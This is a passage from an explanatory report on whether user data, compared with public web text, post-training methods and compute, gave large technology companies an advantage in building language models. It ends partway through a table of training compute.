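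None of this was OpenAI's own user data, but outsiders cannot inspect all of it. OpenAI has never released Books1 and Books2, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes, and describes them only as books from the internet. Public text can also be under copyright. *The Pile* (2021), a widely used open collection, includes books from a private file-sharing site.

Microsoft's use of public text is harder to reconcile with the 2016 argument than OpenAI's, because Microsoft had Bing's search logs, Outlook's email and LinkedIn's profiles, while OpenAI had no user data. Yet to train a model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia used eleven parts of The Pile, two snapshots of Common Crawl, and collections of news articles and stories, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). Meta also trained its first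 Llama model on public sources.

OpenAI stopped publishing the mix of its training data after GPT-3. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates it from tokenizers, the lists of word pieces that OpenAI does publish. Developers build such a list by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what was in the sample. The method correctly identified GPT-2's data as almost entirely English. It estimated that the sample was 62.6 percent computer code for GPT-3.5 and 39 percent non-English text for GPT-4o. The sample for the tokenizer may differ from the data for the model, and the method can't show who wrote the text. Still, OpenAI seems to have added code and non-English text, both of which are plentiful on the open web.

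### Google's larger collection of conversations

Google had more text than OpenAI even without using anyone's email. In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Google trained it on 341 gigabytes of text, about 40 billion words, from what the researchers called "public domain social media conversations". OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on less than an eighth as much text.

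The researchers treated each discussion as a tree, with the first message as the root and the replies as branches. Any path along the branches was a conversation, and the model learned to predict each message from up to seven messages before it. Google filtered out links, bots, offensive posts and other noise, which left 867 million pairs of a context and a reply. The 40 billion words may overstate the amount of distinct text, because one message can appear in the context of many replies.

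Human judges then chatted with Meena and with other chatbots, and marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The final version of Meena averaged 79 percent on the two measures, compared with 86 percent for humans and 56 percent for the best rival chatbots. Across versions of Meena, lower perplexity correlated almost perfectly with higher scores, which was early evidence that next-word prediction alone could produce a good conversationalist.

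Meena shows that Google was not short of text or of the ability to train on it. But it is poor evidence about user data, because the conversations it was trained on were public. Google didn't name their source, though *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) gives Reddit as an example. If that is right, OpenAI was drawing on the same site. Meena is also poor evidence that more text doesn't help, because its input and reply were each limited to 128 tokens, while GPT-2 could take in 1,024, and Google tested it only on conversation. Google also had more computing power than text for a model of this size. It trained Meena on the whole dataset 164 times and had to take steps to stop it from memorizing the data. OpenAI built a more general model than Google's excellent chatbot by using a smaller but more varied collection of text.

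### How good filtered web pages are

Even after GPT-3, most developers believed that a strong model needed hand-picked collections of books, technical papers and social media conversations as well as web pages. If they were right, companies with privileged access to good collections might have kept an advantage. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*.

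"The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM" describes a way to filter Common Crawl for training text. The process discarded the documents that were not in English, about half of the total, then used simple rules to remove spam, menus and other junk, and deleted repeated passages. Only about a tenth of the original documents survived, but they contained five trillion tokens, ten times as many as GPT-3's whole collection.

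The researchers then trained models with the same design and the same amount of training, but on different data. They measured the models' average accuracy on six tasks, where random guessing would average about 37 percent.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, English text, otherwise unfiltered | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The Pile (hand-picked sources with some web pages) | 53.4% | 57.9% |
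| C4 (an older filtered web collection) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |

RefinedWeb beat The Pile by 2.8 points on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one. Compared with the unfiltered text, deleting repeated passages added 1.9 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger, while removing junk added 1.6 and 0.8. In longer training runs, models trained on RefinedWeb matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models of similar size, even though the researchers had deliberately left out Wikipedia and other well-known high-quality sites. Based on this result, the team, which included Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, used web pages for 84 percent of the data for its Falcon models, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

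A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues from universities, Apple, Toyota's research institute and elsewhere gathered 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and ran 416 tests that varied the data but kept the training recipe fixed. Their most successful filter for choosing pages was a simple program trained to recognize text resembling either instructions with answers or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They kept only the 10 percent of pages that it rated highest.

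The choice of examples for this filter mattered a great deal. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with the chosen examples, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 35.7 when the filter looked for pages resembling Wikipedia. Asking people to judge the quality of pages was of limited use.

Li and colleagues also mixed in Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site. This helped models trained on poorly filtered web pages, raising scores by 2.2 points with C4, but it lowered scores by 1.2 points with the team's own best selection of web pages. Once web pages are filtered well enough, adding text from elsewhere can lower scores, at least on tests of general language understanding.

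Finally, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 66 percent but used 6.6 times as much computing in training. The 64 percent did not come from web pages alone, because the researchers had added public collections of code and mathematics to the training data. The model was still weaker than its rivals in both subjects.

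These experiments used small models, and nobody has published a comparable test at the size of a 2026 frontier model. Private text could matter more at that scale, once a developer has used up the best of the web. But the experiments do show that a newcomer could reach a respectable level with data that costs almost nothing. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) publicly released 15 trillion cleaned tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with the code that produced them.

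### The same change in pictures

Google's private JFT-300M collection of 300 million automatically labelled pictures had been some of the best evidence for the 2016 argument. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI, which had no image search engine, collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from public websites to train a model called CLIP. The team searched for text that matched any of about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pictures for each, so that common subjects would not dominate the collection. CLIP learned to tell which text belonged to which picture, so the text that website owners had written for their own readers served as free labels.

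CLIP's general-purpose representation of pictures beat that of the best publicly available model trained for ImageNet, though the comparison excludes any models Google had not released. OpenAI didn't release the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. Outsiders at the LAION project published a set of the same size and then one with 5.85 billion pairs, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

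*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports a more direct test, in which researchers replaced pictures from JFT, Google's private collection, with public ones from the photo site Flickr. They trained a "teacher" network on ImageNet, had it label a large number of extra pictures from one of the two collections, and trained a "student" network on ImageNet and the extra pictures together. The largest network in the comparison scored 86.4 percent with Google's pictures and 86.2 percent with the public ones, while the smallest scored 78.1 percent with Google's and 79.9 percent with the public ones. The method ignored JFT's own labels, which Google had partly derived from user feedback, so the results show that the private pictures were hardly more useful than the public ones but don't measure the value of the feedback.

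### Buying and generating data for post-training

A pretrained model continues text, but it doesn't reliably do what a person asks. OpenAI used three steps to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. First, contractors wrote example answers for it to imitate. Next, they ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned from the rankings to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on new prompts, using the second model's scores of its answers as feedback.

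*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the number of training prompts for each step:

| Step | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers to imitate | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings of answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Practice | 0 | 31,144 |

The best evidence in favour of user data in OpenAI's early history is that about 80 percent of the prompts for ranking and all of the prompts for practice came from people using its models through its paid interface. These prompts showed what people wanted from a language model, which contractors could only guess. But OpenAI needed only a few tens of thousands of prompts, because each ranking covered four to nine answers and so gave 6 to 36 pairs to learn from. A company with a modest number of customers could collect that many, and Google and Facebook had no records in 2016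 of people giving instructions to a language model. OpenAI could also start without customers, because contractors wrote most of the prompts for the first step.

Since then, developers have found ways to do part of this work without human judgements. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. If a model writes 16 solutions to a problem and 4 are right, scoring each right answer 1 and each wrong one 0 gives an average of 0.25. Training makes the four right solutions more likely, because they scored above average, and the other twelve less likely. Textbooks, competitions and code repositories supply the problems and answers, so the developer does not need a record of what users do.

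DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, made the method famous in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero from its pretrained model using only automatic rewards for correct answers and the right format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). No human wrote solutions for it to imitate. Checking answers can be simple. For tests of the finished model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) recommends a program that extracts the final answer, rounds it if necessary and compares it with the correct one.

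R1-Zero could reason well, but its writing was hard to read and it switched between languages. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek therefore alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. At one stage it had the model generate many solutions, kept the best, and combined them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. In the last stage, it brought back a model of human preferences to judge tasks that have no single correct answer. Automatic marking therefore replaced human feedback only where a computer can check the answer, as in algebra. For tasks such as writing a condolence letter, a company with a popular chatbot may well have an advantage in learning what makes a good response. Developers nevertheless often use automatic marking, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

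### Whether public text is running out

Public text could be a temporary substitute for user data. If developers use it all, or websites restrict access to it, the companies with private data might still lead eventually.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026, as PBS later reported. In a 2024 update, the team at the research institute Epoch AI moved the most likely date to 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. One reason was that developers had learned to get more out of the same text, partly by training on it several times.

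The forecast compares the supply of training text with the demand for it. Google's index has roughly 250 billion pages, and an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens, which gives some 440 trillion tokens. The researchers' fuller calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion. They assumed that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to use once duplicates are removed, but that a model can usefully train on the same text several times. These adjustments give an effective supply of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years.

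The supply of public text grows much more slowly. FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and now has more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). FineWeb therefore grew by less than a quarter in about two years, while training sets growing at the forecast rate would have become almost six times larger. But frontier developers no longer say how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has reached the limit. The leading models improved rapidly in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that any limit on text hasn't stopped their progress.

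Some public text now also costs money. Reddit, whose links OpenAI had used to build WebText, agreed to sell access to its posts to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI three months later. OpenAI also signed deals with news publishers such as News Corp and the Financial Times. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. These costs favour rich developers over poor ones, but they don't particularly favour companies with many users, since Google and OpenAI could both buy access to the same Reddit posts.

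Developers can also generate text with their own models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. Developers can therefore generate enough text, but its quality is a problem. Models that train repeatedly on the output of other models can become repetitive and lose touch with how people write, although mixing in human text reduces the damage. The approach works best in fields such as mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can filter out mistakes, and DeepSeek's R1 is an example of its success there.

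The most important estimate for the 2016 argument, by Villalobos and colleagues, is that adding all private text from social platforms and messaging services to the public web would postpone the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, because training sets were growing so fast. They calculated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging services such as WhatsApp about another quadrillion.

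A lead of a year and a half would still be very valuable to a company that had all this text to itself, but no company does. Meta owns several of the largest platforms, and Tencent and others own the rest. The researchers also expected social media posts to be of lower quality than web pages, and thought training on private messages would gravely violate privacy and probably be challenged in court.

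## What companies could do with their own user data

Private messages would add a lot of text to a training set, but only if the company can use them. People who expected data-rich companies to lead in 2016 assumed that these companies could and would train on the data they held, and that this would start a feedback loop competitors couldn't match. In practice, a training team may use only part of its company's data, and only part of that improves a general-purpose model.

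Meta owns WhatsApp but doesn't have the text of its users' messages, because WhatsApp encrypts them so that only the people in a conversation can read them.

### Promises to customers

Apple markets privacy as a feature of its phones. When it introduced its own language models in June 2024, it wrote that it does not train them on users' private personal data or on their interactions with its products. It trained them on licensed data and web pages that its crawler had collected, much as a startup would have done.

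In April 2025, Apple described a way to learn a little from private email. Apple starts with a large set of artificial emails, turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sends the lists to devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the lists with a few real emails and reports which artificial email is closest. Random noise in the reports prevents Apple from telling what any single device chose. Apple learns which of its artificial emails are realistic, which helps it improve a feature that summarizes email, but it learns far less than it could by reading the real emails.

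Nobody outside Apple can measure how much the promise set Apple back. The promise is unlikely to be the main reason Apple trails, because OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without data from anyone's phone.

Google has made its promises about training data mainly to businesses. Google Cloud tells customers that it does not use their prompts, or the answers they receive, to train its underlying models. Google also promises organizations that use Workspace, its package of email, documents and spreadsheets, that it won't use their content to train generative models for anyone else without permission. Banks and law firms would be unlikely to store their files with Google otherwise. Google therefore earns money from storing an enormous collection of contracts, reports and business correspondence that it has promised not to train those models on without permission. Much of this text is probably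 better written than the average web page.

### Regulators

European privacy rules delayed Meta's plan to train AI on its European users' posts. Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads on the company's privacy compliance in the European Union (EU), about the plan in March 2024, according to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Meta wanted to use only what adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The campaign group noyb called on authorities in eleven countries to act because Meta did not intend to ask for consent. The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024) reported that the regulator asked Meta to wait in June, and that Meta agreed but said it was disappointed.

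The regulator then asked its European counterparts for a common position, which they published in December 2024. Meta revised its plan to give users clearer notices and more time, simplify the objection form, and add steps to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. Meta could begin training on the posts on 27 May 2025, almost a year later than it had intended.

A German consumer association tried at the last moment to stop Meta from training AI on user data, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected its request on 23 May. The law firm Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) explains the reasoning. Under the EU's data protection law, a company can process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and people's rights don't outweigh it. The court found that Meta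 met all three conditions, partly because users could object or make their posts private without much trouble.

The court also considered sensitive information, such as health and religion, which the law protects more strictly. It held that people who publicly post such details about themselves have chosen to make them public. For details posted by someone else, it compared Meta to a search engine, which has to remove material about a person when that person asks.

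The consumer association had also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine one person's data from several services. The court decided that putting de-identified posts from Facebook and Instagram in one training set does not count as combining them, because Meta does not link any individual's records. On this reading, European law is fairly permissive about using posts as bulk text but much stricter about the linked profiles that made Facebook's data so valuable to advertisers.

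Freshfields approves of the ruling, but other lawyers don't. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The court decided the case in summary proceedings, and Digital Policy Alert notes that the judgment is final only for those proceedings, so another court could still reach a different conclusion after a full trial.

European regulators delayed Meta's training on European users' public posts by about eleven months. They did not stop Meta from training on public posts by users elsewhere, and Meta's plan never included private posts.

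### Getting at the data inside a company

Amazon was allowed to use at least some of what people said to Alexa, its voice assistant, but its researchers struggled to get access to it. Mihail Eric joined the Alexa AI group as a research scientist in early 2019, when the devices were in more than 100 million homes. He recalls in *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System* (2024) that he waited weeks for access to any internal data. Eric agreed with Amazon's strict controls to protect customers, but they made the tools painful to use. The documentation was also out of date or missing.

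Eric's team also once found that Amazon's annotators had been mislabelling thousands of examples a day for months, because the scheme they used for some of the recordings contained a mistake. To correct it, the team needed support from the annotators' product manager and that person's manager, and then approval of a formal request, which would take months. Nobody on the annotation side would win a promotion for fixing the mistake, and Eric's team gave up.

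Eric also describes problems unrelated to data. Amazon owned one of the world's largest collections of chips suited to training language models, but its researchers often had to run experiments on ordinary processors, which are far too slow for the job. Eric was leading an effort to train larger models and tried to work with a team in Amazon's cloud business that was starting a similar project. After weeks of promises that were only partly kept, the two teams continued separately. Managers also expected every project to help a product, usually within a quarter.

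This is one former employee's view of one part of a very large organization. Eric led work that Amazon didn't back and, according to Fortune (2024), left in July 2021, almost three years before writing about it. But the account is specific and fits Varian's argument that a company needs skills and investment to learn from its data. Eric called Alexa's 500 million devices a "mind-boggling user data moat" but still concluded that the data was not enough.

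Better access to user data might not have changed much. Many requests to a voice assistant are short commands, such as to play a song or set a ten-minute timer. Recordings of them are excellent for training speech recognition, but they contain few explanations or arguments, so a language model would probably learn very little from them.

### Meta's models with and without user data

Meta trained the first Llama model (February 2023) on publicly available data. In the Llama 2 paper, five months later, it wrote that it had used no data from its users in pretraining or fine-tuning, and it said the same of Llama 3 in 2024. Meta reported in July 2024 that the largest Llama 3 model performed about as well as GPT-4 on many tasks. It had therefore come close to the frontier without the user data that was expected to give it an advantage.

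Meta changed the policy with Llama 4 in April 2025. The model card, which appears in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, lists as training data public data, licensed data, and information from Meta's products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant.

Llama 4 was poorly received. Meta advertised a high score on LMArena, a site where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental chat version that Meta had not released. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes in the working notes *Llama 4* that the release seems to have been a failure. Lockwood adds that Meta trained Behemoth, the largest model in the family, on more than 30 trillion tokens, then abandoned it because it performed poorly.

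Meta changed a great deal else at the same time, so we can't conclude that Facebook posts made the model worse. Lockwood and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of public information, describe a new internal design called a mixture of experts. In Llama 4 Maverick, each token goes to a shared part of the network and to one of 128 specialized parts, so most of the network is idle at any moment.

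| | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Data from Meta's products | None | Public posts and conversations with Meta AI |
| Parameters | 405 billion | 400 billion |
| Parameters that process each token | All of them | 17 billion |
| Type of input | Text | Text and images, from the start of pretraining |
| Longest input | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Post-training | Imitating good answers, then learning from ranked pairs | A little imitation, then reinforcement learning, then ranked pairs |

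Meta has published no test that isolates the effect of the posts, which would require training the same model twice, with and without them. European posts can't have affected Llama 4, because it came out seven weeks before Meta could start training on them. The comparison does rule out a large benefit. If posts and chats from the world's biggest social networks were very valuable to a general-purpose model, they should have made up for at least some of the other problems.

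In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, Meta confirms that it trained Muse Spark, part of its next generation of models, on people's interactions with its AI and on data from services like Facebook and Instagram. The summary gives more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio, but not how much of each came from users. Meta also trained Muse Spark on licensed data and on text generated by other models.

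These are much the same kinds of user data that went into Llama 4. Llama 4 disappointed, but Muse Spark 1.3 was five points behind the leaders in September 2026. Something other than access to user data must explain most of that recovery, most likely the new people and new organization that Meta put in place between the two models.

### Clicks in web search

Web search is the strongest case for the feedback loop, and an American court has examined it in detail. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His remedies decision in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) describes user data as essential raw material for a search engine. Google uses it at every stage, from deciding which pages to copy to ranking the results.

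Americans type nine times as many queries into Google as into all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on phones. Google also receives a much wider range of queries. In one analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Microsoft's Bing in a single week, 93 percent appeared only on Google, 4.8 percent only on Bing, and about 2 percent on both.

This breadth matters most for rare queries. Witnesses thought that a competitor could learn to answer about 80 percent of queries fairly quickly, and Mehta found Google's advantage particularly large in the rest, which are unusual, local, or about recent events. This finding supports Ng's earlier argument that a search engine keeps improving with more clicks because so many queries are rare.

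RankEmbed, one of the ranking models that gave Google its edge on unusual questions, learned from part of 70 days of search logs, combined with scores from human raters. This is compatible with Chiou and Tucker's finding that search engines did not get measurably worse when they kept logs for less time, since even Yahoo's shortest retention period, about three months, was longer than 70 days. At least for a model like RankEmbed, having many users matters much more than having a long history of each.

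Google sustained the loop with payments as well as search quality. In 2021 it paid phone makers, browser developers and mobile networks more than $26 billion to make it the default search engine, and the exclusive agreements covered about half of American searches. Those searches brought clicks and advertising revenue, and the revenue funded the next agreements. Judge Mehta also credited Google's engineers and good decisions, and he refused to break up the company because the illegal agreements only partly explained its dominance.

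To weaken the loop, Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors that the government certifies. The ruling separates the data that gave Google an advantage from data that didn't:

| Data | What it contains | Must Google share it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue | Queries and what people did with the results, such as clicking or hovering | Yes, at least twice | It is the core of Google's advantage in scale |
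| RankEmbed's training data | Queries and clicks, without the human scores | Yes, at least twice | Models that learned from it directly improved Google's results |
| Gemini's training data | Any user data that trains generative models in Search or the Gemini app | No | Little evidence that it gives Google's AI products an edge |
| Knowledge Graph | Facts about five billion people, places and things | No | It doesn't come directly from user data |
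| Advertising data | Data for choosing, ranking and pricing search adverts | No | The request was too broad, and its benefit to competition unproven |

The remedy may change because both sides have appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they had asked to argue the case as early as 9 December 2026.

### Whether search data helps Gemini

Of the companies expected to lead in 2016, only Google is at the frontier, and it had the best user data. Yet Mehta found that Google does not pretrain its base Gemini models on queries and clicks. The company had considered doing so but decided that the benefit was not worth the cost. Mehta also found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factual accuracy.

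Some evidence, however, suggests that search data could improve models. In a trial exhibit published by the U.S. Department of Justice, a Google employee comments that anonymized search queries "could be huge" for training, because the team had seen another set of queries raise scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The employee doesn't say by how much. Another comment in the exhibit suggests bundling search data separately and training in two phases, because Google's cloud customers could not use the search-specific datasets. That restriction may have been one of the drawbacks Google weighed, since data that must stay out of the version for paying businesses is less useful for building one general model.

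A Google engineering director, Phiroze Parakh, also testified that the company had used search data to pretrain the model that writes the AI summaries above its search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition*. This need not contradict Mehta, who found that Google's search team gives the base Gemini model extra training for its own purposes. Mehta called the evidence for an advantage sparse after hearing testimony from both sides, though Google had a reason to play down the data's value because it was trying to avoid handing it over.

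In an internal email cited in the same report, a Google employee wrote that search signals would help Gemini's developers give more weight to authoritative pages and less to spam. User data would then help to choose public text instead of serving as text itself. This would give Google an advantage, but there are easy substitutes, such as the Reddit votes that OpenAI used for GPT-2 or the simple page filter that Li and colleagues trained.

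Outsiders can't tell how much user data Google uses now. In a summary for its open Gemma 4 models, Google states that it trains AI on data from its products, such as conversations with the Gemini app. It does not disclose the data sources for its flagship model, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

### Suggestions that programmers accept or reject

Coding assistants come closer than search to providing a feedback loop for language models. When an assistant proposes the next few lines of a program, the programmer either accepts them with one key or keeps typing, and either choice gives the company a free label for the suggestion.

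Anysphere, the startup behind the code editor Cursor, published a measured result from this kind of training in September 2025. It gave its suggestion model a reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepted a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejected it, and 0 when the model suggested nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

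so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance is above 25 percent. After this training, the model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28 percent larger share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had a fifth fewer to read.

The method needs feedback on the current model's suggestions, because feedback on last month's model is much less useful. Cursor had a working version of the feedback loop that people described in 2016. It was handling over 400 million requests a day, so it could release a new model and collect enough reactions to improve it within about two hours. A competitor with a few thousand users couldn't do that, and couldn't buy the data either.

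But the feedback loop improved a small, specialized model at a narrow task. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a programmer may accept code that later turns out to be wrong. And the loop didn't favour the companies that started earlier. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had been showing programmers suggestions from an OpenAI model since 2021, while Anysphere was only founded in 2022.

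### Entrants with more users than the favourites

By 2025, OpenAI had the best collection of conversations with an AI, though it had none when it built its first models. Mehta cites Google's March 2025 estimate that people sent ChatGPT about 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with just over 200 million for Meta AI and 140 million for Google's Gemini app. OpenAI trained on consumers' conversations unless they opted out.

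Anthropic had been more cautious, training on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how the company reversed that default in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic asked existing users to choose by 8 October (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). If they allow training, it keeps their new conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change covers free and paid personal accounts, including sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code. Like Google, Anthropic exempts the customers who would object most, in its case businesses and developers who build on its models.

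Anthropic expected user data to make its models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It hasn't published a measurement of how much the data helped, and OpenAI hasn't published one for ChatGPT. A programming session could well be more useful for training than a click, since it can include the request, the model's attempts, the error messages and the user's corrections.

Market shares offer rough evidence that having the most chat data does not secure a lasting lead. OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the American chatbot market, Gemini 7 percent and Claude 3 percent. Claude is now ahead of OpenAI's best model on the Intelligence Index, and Gemini is just behind it. However, Claude is especially popular with programmers, and a count of chatbot users may miss much of that work. Anthropic also moved into first place after it began training on consumers'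 chats by default, so the data may have helped. But it was a serious competitor before then, with a small fraction of OpenAI's users.

Some of the presumed leaders still expect their own data to help. In June 2026, Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's models and chips, told CNBC that the models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, and hoped to change that within a year. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) lists proprietary data, Amazon's own chips and the size of its cloud business among the things Amazon would rely on to catch up, though this is Stan's summary, not a quotation from DeSantis. So far there is little sign that the data has helped. Even on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, where knowing how Amazon works ought to help most, Ergo did much worse than Claude Opus 5.5.

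## Compute: what was owned and what was spent on one model

Amazon is also counting on its chips and the size of its cloud business to catch up, but it already had both while its models were falling behind. Computing power could still explain who leads if we separate three quantities that people often confuse: the chips a company owns, the chips its AI researchers can use, and the compute they use to train one model.

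At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind probably used about a third of that, and the rest went to Google's other products and its cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all the chips they used.

Epoch AI counts chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. Google's seventh-generation TPU, which Google designed itself, counts as 2.3. The compute used to train a model depends on how many chips train it, how fast they work and for how long. If 1,000 H100s each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half their peak speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, they perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in a week, enough to train GPT-3. With a million H100s, a laboratory could run dozens of training runs on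 the scale of GPT-4 at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### How much compute a model takes

When a language model processes a token, it does roughly two operations for each of its parameters, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore estimated training compute as

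C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, so training it took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, also measured how a language model's loss falls as compute grows. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of WebText2. The loss followed a power law, as it had in Baidu's 2017 study, and the exact shape of the network hardly mattered. If a developer divides its compute, C, sensibly between a larger model and more text, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

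Small cuts in loss can bring large gains in ability. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which cuts the loss by about 30 percent under Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size (exponent −0.076). The score on Natural Questions rose from 4 percent for GPT-2 to 29.9 percent for GPT-3. The loss curves were also smooth enough that a laboratory could train small models, extend the line, and estimate how good a much more expensive model would be before paying for it.

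Kaplan and colleagues wrongly concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. By their estimate, ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, DeepMind trained over 400 models and found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early part of training, which made large models trained on little text look better than they were.

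DeepMind's formula for the loss has three parts:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict every next word. The second part is the error from having too few parameters and the third is the error from reading too little text. Minimizing the total for a fixed amount of compute gives roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For the compute that OpenAI spent on GPT-3, the formulas give:

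| | Parameters | Tokens read | Error from size | Error from text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| About 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.96 |

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU benchmark, over 7 points more than Gopher, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). It also beat Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model, which used nearly 50 percent more compute.

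The Chinchilla paper made training text more important, alongside compute, because it found that the best use of the compute spent on GPT-3 would have needed a trillion tokens, twice OpenAI's whole collection. But a developer could find that much text on the public web. Knowing how to divide compute between model size and training text was also very valuable, and DeepMind published its findings.

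### From Meena to Grok 4

Developers now rarely publish model sizes, so the figures for recent models are Epoch AI's estimates. The figures for older models and DeepSeek's V3 come from putting published sizes into the formula above.

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Tokens read | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google, January 2020 | 2.6 billion | About 10 trillion, in 164 passes | 1.6 × 10²³ |
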